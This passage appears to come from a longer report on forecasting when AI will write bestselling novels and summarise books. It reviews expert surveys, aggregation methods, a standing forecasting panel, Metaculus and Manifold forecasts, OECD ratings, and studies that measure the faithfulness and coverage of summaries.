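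The effect was reversed for the essay in 2019. The median wait for a 50% chance was 10 years among respondents who named years, but those who gave probabilities had a median of 50% at five years. This may be because respondents treat the years in the question as a hint about what is reasonable. Zhang and colleagues asked about 1, 5 and 10 years, whereas AI Impacts asks about 10, 20 and 50, and seeing 50 years on the form may make a long wait seem normal. Each group had fewer than 20 people, however, so this is only a guess.

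Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. That is reasonable, but it makes the aggregate date depend on a decision about the questionnaire. The 2023 survey's date for the broadest milestone would have been about 2040 if they had used only one of the forms, and about 2057 if they had used only the other.

The description of a milestone can matter even more. In 2023, some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The aggregate medians were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, though they point to two differences between the questions. Only the task question included an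 instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one before they answered the occupation question.

Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they entered it, then extended each person's rate of progress in a straight line. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years from the task question and far from the 93 years from the occupation question. This gives some support to the earlier date, but progress in a single area of research is different from the ability to do all human work.

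Respondents might give a much later date when asked about the occupation of novelist than when asked about one bestselling novel. A novelist also chooses subjects, revises after an editor's comments and builds a readership over many books, and respondents who consider these tasks may well add decades to their forecasts.

### How the forecasts moved

The aggregate date for the broadest milestone hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, going from 2061 to 2060. It then fell to 2047 in little more than a year, during which OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The dates for the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys changed less. They became earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year earlier.

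Among respondents who named years, the estimated wait for the bestseller fell by about six years, the largest drop of all 32 tasks. Respondents estimate the wait from the day of the survey, and the two surveys were fourteen months apart, so people who had not changed their minds would also have given a wait about a year shorter. Correcting for this leaves a drop of about five years for the bestseller and none for the history essay.

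The drop for the bestseller may well be real. If opinion had not changed, a difference this large would turn up by chance about four times in a thousand (*p* = 0.0038). Grace and colleagues ran the same test on all 32 tasks, and seven passed the usual 5% threshold, when one or two would be expected to pass by chance. The bestseller had the strongest result, though it would still fail the strictest correction for running so many tests.

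The evidence for the earlier and apparently larger change, from 2059 to 2034, is weaker. It comes from 27 people surveyed in 2016 and 35 mostly different people surveyed in 2019. When Zhang and colleagues tested the milestones one at a time, they found a statistically significant change in only three, not including the bestseller. A 25-year drop could be due to chance when the groups are this small and the answers range from a few years to a thousand.

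Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to everyone who had answered in 2016, to see whether individuals had changed their minds. They matched 49 people's forecasts of the broadest milestone across the two surveys. The group's aggregate date moved from 2062 to 2076, but this change was not statistically significant either. Only one of the people they reached again gave years for the bestseller milestone, and that person expected a 50% chance of it in 70 years.

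Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. The later dates don't necessarily mean that researchers became more pessimistic. If researchers in both 2016 and 2023 thought a task was ten years away, the forecast would move from 2026 to 2033. The forecast for writing a bestseller moved earlier, from 2049 to 2033 at the latest, so the expected wait fell from 33 years to ten or less.

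The timing suggests that forecasts for writing moved because researchers had seen machines write better. Zhang and colleagues think the earlier date forecast in 2019 may reflect new language models built on the transformer, the design that most of today's models use. The 2023 survey followed a year in which millions of people had seen ChatGPT write. Updating on such evidence is reasonable, but it means that the survey dates partly reflect recent demonstrations. Respondents in October 2023 could have tried GPT-4 or Claude 2, but none of the stronger models that followed.

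### Who replied

In AI Impacts' surveys, 17% of the people reached took part in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Such rates are normal for large surveys of experts, but they would distort the results if people with unusual opinions were more likely to reply. For example, someone who expects machines to write novels soon may be more interested in a survey about the future of AI than someone who doesn't take the subject seriously.

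Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague. It described the topic only as the future of AI progress, but it also linked to the earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more. On average, 96% of participants who saw a question answered it.

Grace and colleagues compared public information about 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person on the list. These gaps are large, but most of the characteristics had no clear connection with people's forecasts. Forecasts did differ by region. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected the broadest milestone 11 years earlier than the rest, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply.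 Their lower response rate would make the aggregate date slightly too late.

Few respondents seem to have been enthusiasts, as only 7.6% had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. Adding more conferences to the survey in 2023 did not make much difference to the results. For the bestseller milestone, the aggregate forecasts from people who had published at the two original conferences and people who had not were less than five months apart.

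These checks are fairly reassuring about how well the sample represents AI researchers, but they cover employers and citation counts rather than views about fiction. Two researchers with the same career could have very different ideas of how hard it is to write a novel, and the one with stronger views might be more likely to reply.

### What a single curve leaves out

Adamczewski's main complaint is that the published curves hide how much the respondents disagree. An aggregate probability of 30% could mean that everyone thinks 30%, or that three people in ten are certain the milestone will be reached and the rest think it impossible. In 2023, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for the automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048.

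The bestseller forecasts were similarly spread out. In 2019 the median forecast was a 20% chance within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ran from 2% to 48%. One respondent gave 0% and another 100%. A larger survey does not remove this disagreement. The 2023 aggregate has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 aggregate, but Grace and colleagues explain that this is because more people responded, and does not mean that respondents had begun to agree.

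Another complaint is that the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points. Suppose a person gave the 2016 median answers for the bestseller, which were 10% within 10 years, 50% within 30 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve that matches the first two points does not reach 90% until about 68 years. Adamczewski found that in the worst cases the fitted curve matched two points without regard to the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in five thousand.

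He attributes these cases to the use of squared gaps, which give a difference between 90% and 99.98% the same weight as one between 50% and 59.98%. He recommends a measure that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, or a flexible curve that passes through all three points. But the change makes little difference to the aggregate, because the errors of many individual curves largely cancel out.

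Every gamma curve also approaches 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues point out that this misrepresents anyone who thinks a milestone may never arrive. If a respondent gives machines at most a 40% chance of ever writing a bestseller, the fitted curve still rises past 40% towards 100%. The distortion is greatest in the distant future, so the 90% dates are less reliable than the 50% ones.

The method of combining people's forecasts has a much larger effect. Adamczewski prefers the median of everyone's probabilities for each year to the mean. The two are the same for two people, but they differ if the earlier example includes a third person, with a median of 100 years. The mean of the three curves then reaches 50% after about 29 years, while the median matches the middle person's curve and reaches 50% after 50 years. In the survey data, the median typically starts below the mean and later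 overtakes it. A few people who expect a milestone very soon raise the mean in the early years, and a few who expect it very late lower it afterwards.

On the occupation question, many respondents gave probabilities close to zero even for 2100, while many others gave probabilities close to one. When Adamczewski averaged the curves, the result did not reach 80% until 2843. That date follows mostly from how slowly the most sceptical curves rise, and does not describe the view of any particular group of experts.

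Adamczewski's own summary merges the task and occupation questions and uses the median. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, compared with 2031, 2047 and 2110 for the task question under the original method. The 50% date is later in large part because he includes the occupation question, which news reports and other accounts have mostly ignored. He rates the effect of switching from mean to median as high, but his confidence that the switch is an improvement as "very low". He acknowledges that theory does little to settle the choice, and he chose the median for the practical reason that it gives the same curve whether one combines the probabilities for each year or the years for each probability.

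Adamczewski's advice on reporting is easier to accept than his choice of average. He asks people who quote the survey to give at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% dates, and to show the range of individual answers. In the introduction to their paper, Zhang and colleagues give the 2034 date for the bestseller without a second point or the range of answers. AI Impacts plans to use Adamczewski's code to analyse future rounds of its survey. The code and the 2023 answers are public, so anyone can already use them to examine the spread of opinion behind the more recent forecasts for essays, songs and novels.

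## Standing panels and prediction platforms

The forecast date for an AI bestseller may move between two surveys because people changed their minds or because the second survey reached different people. Zhang and colleagues could track too few people across their surveys to tell which. A standing panel asks the same people questions repeatedly. Its organisers can also reward accuracy, because some questions resolve while the panel is still running. On a prediction platform, anyone can join and revise their forecast on any day.

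### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its panel in June 2025 and plans monthly surveys for at least three years. Over the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public answered the same questions.

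Each survey has only five or six questions, and people spend much longer on them than respondents to AI Impacts' surveys could. The median expert took 44 minutes and the median superforecaster 90. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters half that, plus prizes for accuracy. Its scoring rules give people their best expected score if they report what they really believe. Nobody can win an accuracy prize soon for a forecast about 2040, so the institute mixes distant questions with some that resolve within months. It hopes to learn whether people who do well on the near questions hold different views about the distant ones. Even if they do, people who are right about next year may not be much more likely to be right about 2040.

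Panellists also explain their answers, and wrote 1.7 million words of reasons in the first three surveys, more than 600,000 of them from experts and superforecasters. These reasons can show that two people who gave the same number disagree, or that they understood the question differently. The institute dropped one question, about AI in school classrooms, from its analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

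The experts who respond to a panel can still differ from those invited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned with AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited experts but only 8% of respondents. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences hardly changed the institute's main results. Panels also lose members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second rounds, but the drop before the third was only 4%.

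In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its first survey about how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The scale runs from 5, for something like a leading brand of windscreen wiper, to 10, for an event like the rise of humans, with electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes were small, but 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a level. Surveying different people each time could have revealed the small rise in the average, but not that a quarter of individuals had changed their forecasts this much.

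### Novels in the panel's scenarios

No question in the first three surveys is only about writing. Novels come up in a question about AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute wrote three scenarios for that question, covering research, software, creative work, household robots and more.

| Scenario for 2030 | What AI can write | Average expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Respectable short stories; full-length novels need heavy human rewriting to remove plot holes and changes of style | 28% |
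| Moderate | 100,000-word novels that a mainstream publisher could release after the usual editing | 49% |
| Rapid | Novels of Pulitzer or Booker Prize calibre by the standards of 2025 | 23% |

The scenarios concern what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A system must be about as reliable as a professional, and its computing must cost no more than a professional's salary for the same working time. Many questions about AI novels set no such cost limit. The descriptions also form a usable series of milestones for fiction, although "calibre" is no easier to judge here than in the bet between Marcus and Brundage.

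The percentages are harder to use, because each scenario combines several predictions. In the rapid scenario, the system that writes the novel also adapts it into a film and negotiates the contracts, and robots can repair the plumbing in any home in the world. The institute told respondents to choose the best overall match, so someone who expects superb novels but clumsy robots might choose the moderate scenario. There is no option below "slow", so people who expect even less progress also have to choose it.

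### What the 23% meant

The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match when it polls them in December 2030. For the rapid scenario, the average expert's answer was 23%. The first version of the institute's report described this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario, although the institute had not asked for the probability of each scenario.

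Readers objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. If pollsters are confident that a candidate will get 45% of the vote in a two-person race, her chance of winning is close to zero. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

Two experts can both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs about how likely the rapid scenario is to be the best match. Suppose the first expert gives this a probability *p*. She expects 80% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it is the best match, and 15% if it isn't, because people judge the same systems differently. The expected share is then 0.8*p* + 0.15(1 − *p*), which equals 23% when *p* is about 12%. If the second expert expects shares of 60% and 2% instead, an answer of 23% implies a probability of about 36%. The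 expected share has to equal the probability only if an expert expects the whole panel to choose the rapid scenario when it is the best match and nobody to choose it otherwise.

Whether progress has been "rapid" is a matter of opinion, so the institute asked about votes, which give it a definite result to score forecasts against. But it could have kept the poll and asked for the probability that most panellists would choose a given scenario, much as it did in its 2026 question about artificial general intelligence.

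Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities of the same three scenarios in a survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The average for the rapid scenario was 14.0% among economists, 16.1% among AI experts, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public. All four averages are below 23%, as one might expect if some panellists would vote for the rapid scenario whatever happened, but the difference may also be because the survey asked different people.

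In February 2026, the standing panel answered a shorter version of this survey, and its median expert gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the longer survey by Karger and colleagues. The longer survey had a larger proportion of economists, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the median economist also gave 20% on the panel and 10% in the longer survey. Opinions may have shifted over the winter. The two surveys may also have attracted different people, since the longer one took about eight hours on average and only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished it. A twofold difference between two carefully chosen groups of experts is a good reason not to rely on either figure alone.

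### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus has no fixed panel. It uses each person's latest forecast and gives more weight to recent ones. For a yes-or-no question, the published figure is the weighted median of everyone's probabilities. For a date, Metaculus takes a weighted average of everyone's probability distributions. If the forecasts are numbered from oldest to newest, the weight of forecast *n* is proportional to e^√*n*. On a question with 270 forecasters, the 21 most recent forecasts carry about half the weight. The published figure can therefore respond to news even if most people never update their forecasts, but it effectively depends on far fewer people than the total shown on the page.

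The table shows past forecasts on Metaculus' two bestseller questions. The question about the chance of a bestseller before 2030 has been open since November 2020, and the question about the date has been open since July 2022.

| | Probability before 2030 | Median date | Middle half of the date forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 65% (266 forecasters) | 20 October 2029 (98 forecasters) | January 2027 to January 2036 |
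| July 2025 | | 17 March 2029 (98 forecasters) | November 2026 to March 2034 |
| October 2025 | 52% (270 forecasters) | 25 October 2029 (99 forecasters) | March 2027 to March 2035 |

In December 2024 the two forecasts were inconsistent. The median date of 20 October 2029 implied a slightly more than 50% chance before 2030, but the Metaculus community gave 65% on the other question. The date question's wording is, if anything, looser ("AI-generated" rather than "written by a language model"), so its forecast should have implied the higher probability. By October 2025 the forecasts agreed, at about 52%.

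Some of the fall from 65% to 52% should have happened without any news, because the deadline was closer. If the yearly chance of such a book is constant, ten months without one would reduce 65% to about 58%. Given how Metaculus weights forecasts, a few new or returning forecasters could account for the rest, so the fall does not necessarily show a loss of confidence in AI writing.

On the same assumption, ten months without a bestseller should have moved the median date ten months later, but on the Metaculus date question it moved by five days. Forecasters may have become slightly more optimistic, or most of them may not have looked at the question again. An old forecast still counts, with a small weight, even if its author has forgotten it.

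Forecasters were much more confident that AI would be able to answer questions about a novel than that it would write a bestseller. Also in December 2024, 402 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions...* together gave a 99% chance of success before 2030. The gap doesn't measure how much harder they thought it was to write a novel, because a bestseller also needs a publisher and buyers.

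### How Manifold sets a price

On Manifold, the forecast is the price of a "yes" share, which pays one unit of play money (Ṁ1) if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying at any price below Ṁ0.60. Buyers trade with a pool of shares that adjusts the price automatically, so they don't have to wait for a seller. Larger bets move the price further, so the forecast in effect gives more weight to people who are willing to bet more.

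In a simple version of this system, the number of "yes" shares in the pool multiplied by the number of "no" shares must stay the same. The price is the number of "no" shares divided by the total, so a pool with 100 of each has a price of 50%. After somebody bets Ṁ12 on "yes", the pool holds 112 "no" shares and about 89 "yes" shares, and the price rises to 56%.

Such a small pool makes the price easy to move. Manifold gives new users Ṁ1,000, and in the simple example above, a newcomer who bet all of it on "yes" would raise the price from 50% to 99%. In April 2026, Manifold showed a 34% chance that a book crediting an AI as its author would become a *New York Times* bestseller by the end of 2028. The question was created by an AI agent named Terminator2. Apparently only two people had traded on it, for a total of Ṁ12, so the 34% is almost no evidence of what informed people believe.

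Other questions attract more traders. Manifold's *Will a book claimed to be written by an AI make the...*, which closed at the end of 2025, had 77 traders, while 531 people traded on its *Will Yudkowsky and Soares' book get on the NYT bestseller list...* (2025), staking about Ṁ260,000. Both markets concerned the same newspaper's list in the same year, but traders could look up the subject and authors of Yudkowsky and Soares' book, whereas they had no existing AI book whose sales prospects they could study.

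Thinly traded markets can also give inconsistent probabilities. In April 2026, one Manifold market gave a 95% chance that a novel from one of the five biggest publishers would turn out to be the work of an AI by 2028, while another gave only a 75% chance that an AI would be able to write a passable novel before 2028. A novel that a major publisher had accepted would presumably be passable, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The detailed rules may explain part of the gap, for example if one market allows human help, but the gap may also persist because few people trade on both questions.

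### Distant closing dates

In December 2025, a few weeks before its deadline, the market on a book claimed to be by an AI stood at 3%. Anyone certain of "no" could pay Ṁ97 and receive Ṁ100 in January, a reasonable profit for a few weeks' wait, but evidently not enough to bring the price to zero. If the market had closed in 2050, the same profit would have taken 25 years, and traders would have had little reason to correct an error of several percentage points. Low probabilities for distant events may therefore be too high because traders gain little by lowering them.

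Metaculus forecasters don't tie up money, but they too may wait years for a score. The question about the date of the first AI bestseller stays open until the end of 2099 if no such book appears. A forecaster who expects the book in the 2040s gains little by returning each month to refine the estimate.

Forecasts on distant questions can also be unstable. In October 2025, Metaculus had a question on whether AI will be the main author of at least a quarter of the *New York Times*' number-one fiction bestsellers by 2050. The community's probability was 32% at one point that month and 25% at another, with 132 forecasters both times. It is hard to think of news that would justify a seven-point change in a forecast for 2050 within a few weeks, so it is more likely that a few people revised their forecasts.

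### Rating AI on tests for people

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, had computer scientists judge whether current AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, which tests people's literacy and numeracy. It wanted a measure of AI that education and employment officials could compare with human skills. Most benchmarks test narrow tasks and don't provide that comparison.

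For the 2016 pilot, experts met for two days to discuss the 113 questions. They also forecast which questions AI would be able to answer five years later. The meeting was expensive and left little time for individual thought. For later rounds, the OECD adapted the Delphi method, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A core group of 10 to 15 experts completed the survey and discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting.

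The last step did not work. Baret, Révai and colleagues report that the experts often explained in the meeting how they would change their ratings, but none went back to the survey to do so. The numerical results therefore reflect the experts' views before the discussion, and the OECD had to supplement them with the conclusions of the meeting. The method still has an advantage over a survey that people complete alone, because an expert who knows of a system that the others haven't heard of can tell them about it in the meeting.

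The experts judged that AI could answer about 55% of the literacy questions in 2016 and 80% in 2021. These questions test the ability to find and understand information in fairly short texts. They don't require any writing, so even a perfect score would not show that a system could summarise or write a novel.

In 2025 the OECD published a set of scales for measuring AI abilities, including one for language and one for creativity. Each has five levels, with the fifth roughly equivalent to human ability. The OECD placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 3 on both. The scales let officials follow progress across many abilities without learning the details of each benchmark. But each level covers a wide range of skill, and neither scale gives a date for reaching the next level.

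### Choosing between the sources

The standing panel is the best of these sources for finding out whether informed opinion about AI is changing, and why. It would be more useful for forecasting AI's progress in writing if the institute asked about the three descriptions of novels separately from robots and research, because the current scenario question doesn't give a probability for a Pulitzer-calibre novel by 2030.

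For the bestseller list, Metaculus is a better guide than Manifold's market, which had only two traders, as long as the Metaculus forecast of 52% is read as "about even" as of October 2025. A careful reader would also check whether that forecast is consistent with the date question and how recently people had updated. A Manifold price is worth considering when hundreds of people have traded and the deadline is near, as with the market on the book by Yudkowsky and Soares.

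The OECD's ratings are most useful to officials who need to compare AI's skills with those of the workforce. They are a weaker starting point for forecasts about long texts, because the adult literacy questions are short and the ratings use experts' opinions instead of test results. Researchers can ask current systems to write summaries and stories, then examine the results.

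## Measuring summaries of long documents

A grader who doesn't know a book will find it hard to judge a summary of it, and won't notice if a fluent, plausible summary names the wrong murderer. The most thorough method is to split the summary into separate claims, check each against the book, and then look for important events that are missing. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to five language models' summaries of 26 recent works of fiction.

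### Choosing the books

A model may have memorised an older book during training, so Kim and colleagues used books from 2023 and 2024. To avoid paying people to read them, they recruited 14 readers who had already read at least one such book for pleasure. But the training data of a model from 2026 probably includes reviews of these books, so its results on them would not be comparable with those from 2024.

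Graders also need the source text to check whether a summary is accurate. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, language models compared the summaries without receiving the books and judged only which was more complete, so a summary could have won because it contained invented events.

### Checking claims and omissions

Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 split each summary into claims that made sense on their own, so "she leaves him" would become "Mara leaves Tom". Readers then marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and quoted passages from the book as evidence.

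Readers also need a rule about which inferences to accept, since novels leave a lot unsaid. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which uses a language model as the checker, accepts paraphrases and reasonable conclusions from the text. It treats a wrong name or number as a different type of error from material that isn't in the text.

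Checking the claims in a summary can't reveal what it omits, so somebody has to list the source's key points before seeing any summary. For *LCFO* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), human writers composed about 15 questions on the key points of each document of roughly 5,000 words, and raters decided which questions a summary answered.

Here is a very short story as an example:

> Mara, a ferry pilot, finds out that the harbour master is selling the lifeboat's fuel. She tells her brother Tom, who warns the harbour master. In the next storm the lifeboat runs out of fuel, and two fishermen drown. Mara gives the fuel records to the police. Tom leaves the island for good.

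Suppose a system summarises it like this:

> Mara, a ferry pilot, learns that the harbour master is selling the lifeboat's fuel and confronts him. When the lifeboat runs out of fuel in a storm, two fishermen drown. Mara then takes the evidence to the police.

The summary makes six claims.

| Claim in the summary | Does the story support it? |
|---|---|
| Mara is a ferry pilot | Yes |
| Mara learns that the harbour master is selling the lifeboat's fuel | Yes |
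| Mara confronts the harbour master | No |
| The lifeboat runs out of fuel in a storm | Yes |
| Two fishermen drown | Yes |
| Mara takes the evidence to the police | Yes |

The story has five key points.

| Key point of the story | Is it in the summary? |
|---|---|
| The harbour master is selling the lifeboat's fuel | Yes |
| Tom warns the harbour master | No |
| The lifeboat runs out of fuel and two men drown | Yes |
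| Mara gives the records to the police | Yes |
| Tom leaves the island | No |

Faithfulness is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%, and coverage is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. An evaluator needs both figures, because the summary "two fishermen drown" would be 100% faithful while leaving out nearly everything. The faithfulness figure depends on how the evaluator splits the text into claims. If the first two claims counted as one, faithfulness would be 4 ÷ 5, or 80%. A system could also raise this figure by adding trivial true claims.

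### What readers found in book summaries

The readers for *FABLES* judged 3,158 claims. The table shows their verdicts, except for the few claims they could not verify. The last column shows how many of each model's summaries the readers criticised for omitting something important.

| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Summaries with omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% | 52% |
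| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% | 81% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% | 65% |

Even at 91%, a typical summary of 23 claims contains about two that the book does not fully support. Only five summaries in the study had no such claims. Most of the unfaithful claims misdescribed an event or a character's situation. In one summary, for example, a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript, which never happens in the book. The book did not directly contradict about half of the unfaithful claims, so refuting them required indirect reasoning.

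GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo were about equally faithful, but readers complained of omissions much more often with GPT-4 Turbo. The omission figures come from readers' general comments, so they reflect what readers noticed and don't measure how much was missing. Claude 3 Opus gave too much weight to a document's ending in at least a fifth of its summaries.

Developers have since replaced all five models, so these results are useful mainly for their method and as a baseline from February 2024.

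### Why counting shared words fails

The earlier example of the king in battle showed that a word-overlap score such as ROUGE can favour a false sentence over a correct paraphrase. The problem gets worse with longer sources. Two good summaries of a novel may pick different events and share few phrases, while a summary that names the wrong murderer may differ from a correct one by one word in 450. Costa-jussà and colleagues add that the score depends heavily on which human summary is used as the reference and doesn't show what is wrong with a text.

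### Automatic checkers on long documents

Checking by hand cost Kim and colleagues about $40 per summary, so they tested whether language models could do it. They used 723 claims from seven of the books. Readers had marked 654 of these claims as faithful and 69 as unfaithful. A checker that approved everything would have been right 90% of the time, so they reported how well each checker identified the unfaithful claims. Their measure, F1, combines the share of unfaithful claims that the checker flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

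The best checker, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book, scored 0.58 out of 1. A checker would get this score if, for example, it flagged 40 of the 69 unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged 29 faithful ones. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.39 with the entire book and 0.25 with only the five passages that best matched each claim. Newer models may do much better, but selecting passages has a basic weakness. One reader remarked that some claims were so general that 20 or 30 quotations could have supported them.

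In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) examined six factual-consistency checkers designed for short texts. For each sentence of a summary, their program found the most similar sentences in the source, added some neighbouring sentences and kept the score of the best-matching passage. It then averaged these scores. With a checker called AlignScore, the average for summaries of European court judgments was 0.36 with no neighbouring sentences, 0.52 with one on each side and 0.64 with two. Because the summaries were the same each time, a threshold such as 0.5 would mean little without a fixed passage size.

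Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the summaries without changing their meaning, for instance by replacing "he is alive" with "he is not dead". The scores should have stayed the same, but all six checkers scored some of the reworded summaries differently. On stories and court judgments, most checkers also gave lower scores to broad claims that resembled many parts of the source. The checkers may be bad at combining scattered evidence, or the broad claims may really have been wrong more often. The experiment can't show which explanation is right without human verdicts on the claims.

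*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores summaries by having a language model write and answer questions. The coverage score is the share of 6 to 12 questions about the source that the summary answers. For consistency, the model writes questions about the summary, answers them from both texts and compares the answers. The paper tested whether these scores ranked summarising systems in the same order as human experts did, using a correlation where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. On government reports, the highest correlations were 0.52 for coverage and 0.27 for consistency. QuestEval, an older question-based metric, scored −0.36 for coverage and −0.18 for consistency, so it tended to favour systems the experts ranked lower. These figures are rough because they come from 17 reports and 12 systems.

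Improving one quality can also harm the other. When Nguyen and colleagues had a model revise summaries of scientific papers using the gaps and errors it had found, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59 but consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

Omissions are hard to detect even in short texts. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) made 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, one including a chosen fact and the other omitting it. Given one summary of each type, the best existing method they tried identified the incomplete one 64% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

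One way to test whether a summary includes a particular fact is to change that fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measure how far the probability a language model assigns to the summary falls. It should fall more if the summary includes the fact. This method raised the success rate to between 76% and 83%, but the rate dropped to about 60% after the researchers corrected for the effect of rewording alone. They used excerpts of at most 3,500 characters and had already chosen the fact to look for. Someone evaluating summaries of novels would first have to decide which of thousands of facts matter.

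### How human ratings mislead

Human verdicts have problems too when raters give one verdict on a whole summary. Under a strict rule, one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that raters approve a summary when most of it is right. They had five language models judge each sentence separately in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled. On two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence verdicts better than they matched the strict rule with all five models. On the other two, this was true with three of the five.

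Zhang, Feng and Zhou also reviewed by hand 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and confirmed 61 as real errors. The summaries were short, averaging between two and eight sentences. The bias may be worse for book summaries, where a rater has more sentences to check and a much longer source to remember, but they did not test this.

In the lifeboat example, a rater who averages over the claims would probably approve the summary because five of the six are right. Such a rating is almost useless for judging whether a system has reached a milestone that permits only a few errors.

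### Is summarisation solved?

In *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) had people compare summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human-written ones, using texts the models had not been trained on. The models did better on fluency and factual accuracy, and Pu, Gao and Wan concluded that earlier approaches to summarisation had become "less meaningful".

Other experiments seemed to favour language models over human writers. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2024) reported that models received 83% of the votes for the best summary of a scientific paper, though random voting would have given them 67% because they wrote two of the three summaries on each ballot. The experiment used only 30 samples, and the researchers warned against concluding that the models were superior. In a larger sample of about 250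 documents, Costa-jussà and colleagues found that raters scored GPT-4o-mini's shortest summaries about 7% higher than those of human writers.

In June 2026, by contrast, Liu and colleagues reported that raters preferred human summaries to those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The study used 1,820 documents from five datasets: Chinese web novels, scientific papers, groups of news articles, recorded conference talks and EU laws in 24 languages. Three raters ranked the six summaries of each document, and they preferred the human one in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. On scales from 1 to 5, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' on informativeness and faithfulness, but those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than the human ones on coherence.

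Liu and colleagues argue that earlier raters, who only chose the summary they preferred, may have rewarded fluent writing and overlooked thin content. But Liu's raters also gave an overall ranking and still preferred the human summaries, so this can't be the full explanation. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness separately may have made Liu's raters pay more attention to content.

The length of the source probably also matters. Liu and colleagues divided the scientific papers into three groups by length and compared the scores that language models gave the summaries. Human-written summaries led model-written ones in informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest, and in faithfulness by 0.26 and 0.57. Models could therefore match people at summarising a 5,000-word article and still be clearly behind on a book.

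### Checking against the source or the world

A claim in a summary can be true even if it isn't in the source. Liu and colleagues ran four automatic checkers that split summaries into claims and used both the source and web pages as evidence. Human summaries scored higher on average than the models' summaries with all four checkers. When the checkers could use only the source, human summaries still scored about 0.06 higher on four of the datasets, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the scientific papers, however, human summaries scored 0.69 and the models' summaries averaged 0.74.

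The human summaries of those papers were news articles for the general public, and journalists often add background that isn't in the paper. Checking a summary against the paper alone would count this background as an error even if it is true. The right check depends on the task. A science journalist should explain an unfamiliar term, but someone summarising a contract should not add clauses that are common in other contracts.

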